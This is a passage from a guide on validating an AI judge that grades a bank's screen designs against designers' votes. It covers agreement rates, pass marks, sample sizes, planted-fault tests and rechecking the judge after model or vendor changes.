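| Designers' vote | Expected number of pairs, out of 400 | Chance that another designer sides with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 102 | 81% |
| 4–1 | 141 | 69% |
| 3–2 | 157 | 56% |

Under the comparison in step 6, a designer would score about 65% and a coin flip 50%, with ties among the other four counting as half. A reasonable pass mark would require the judge to score no more than 5 percentage points below the designers, with 95% confidence. A 10-point margin would be too lenient because designers would score only about 15 points above a coin flip.

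A judge exactly as good as another designer would pass about 80% of the time with 400 pairs, but only about half the time with 200. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the 50 to 100 items recommended for general use are too few for close design choices.

The bank could also require 75% agreement on unanimous pairs. A judge as good as another designer would usually reach this, and one with a true agreement rate of 65% almost never would. A separate pass mark for the 3–2 pairs makes little sense, because another designer would side with the majority only slightly more often than chance. When the judge is in use, a designer should decide such close cases.

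In a test with planted faults, the number of faults matters as much as the share the judge catches. Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that catching 12 of 12 severe cases is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. Catching 79 of 79 raises that lower limit to 95.4%.

If one head of design makes the final choice, the bank should test against that person instead. Calderon and colleagues describe a single-expert version of the test, which checks whether the judge or the less experienced graders match the expert better.

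The bank should recheck the judge whenever its model, prompt or rubric changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse. The bank can detect such a change by running the new judge on the 400 saved pairs, without asking the designers to vote again.

Saved pairs don't help when the bank starts using a new model to design the screens, because the judge may make different errors on the new model's work, so the designers need to judge a fresh sample. Regular checks are also sensible because some vendors don't give their models dated version names, so the judge could change without the bank noticing. A check of 50 new pairs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it can detect a serious decline but not a small one.
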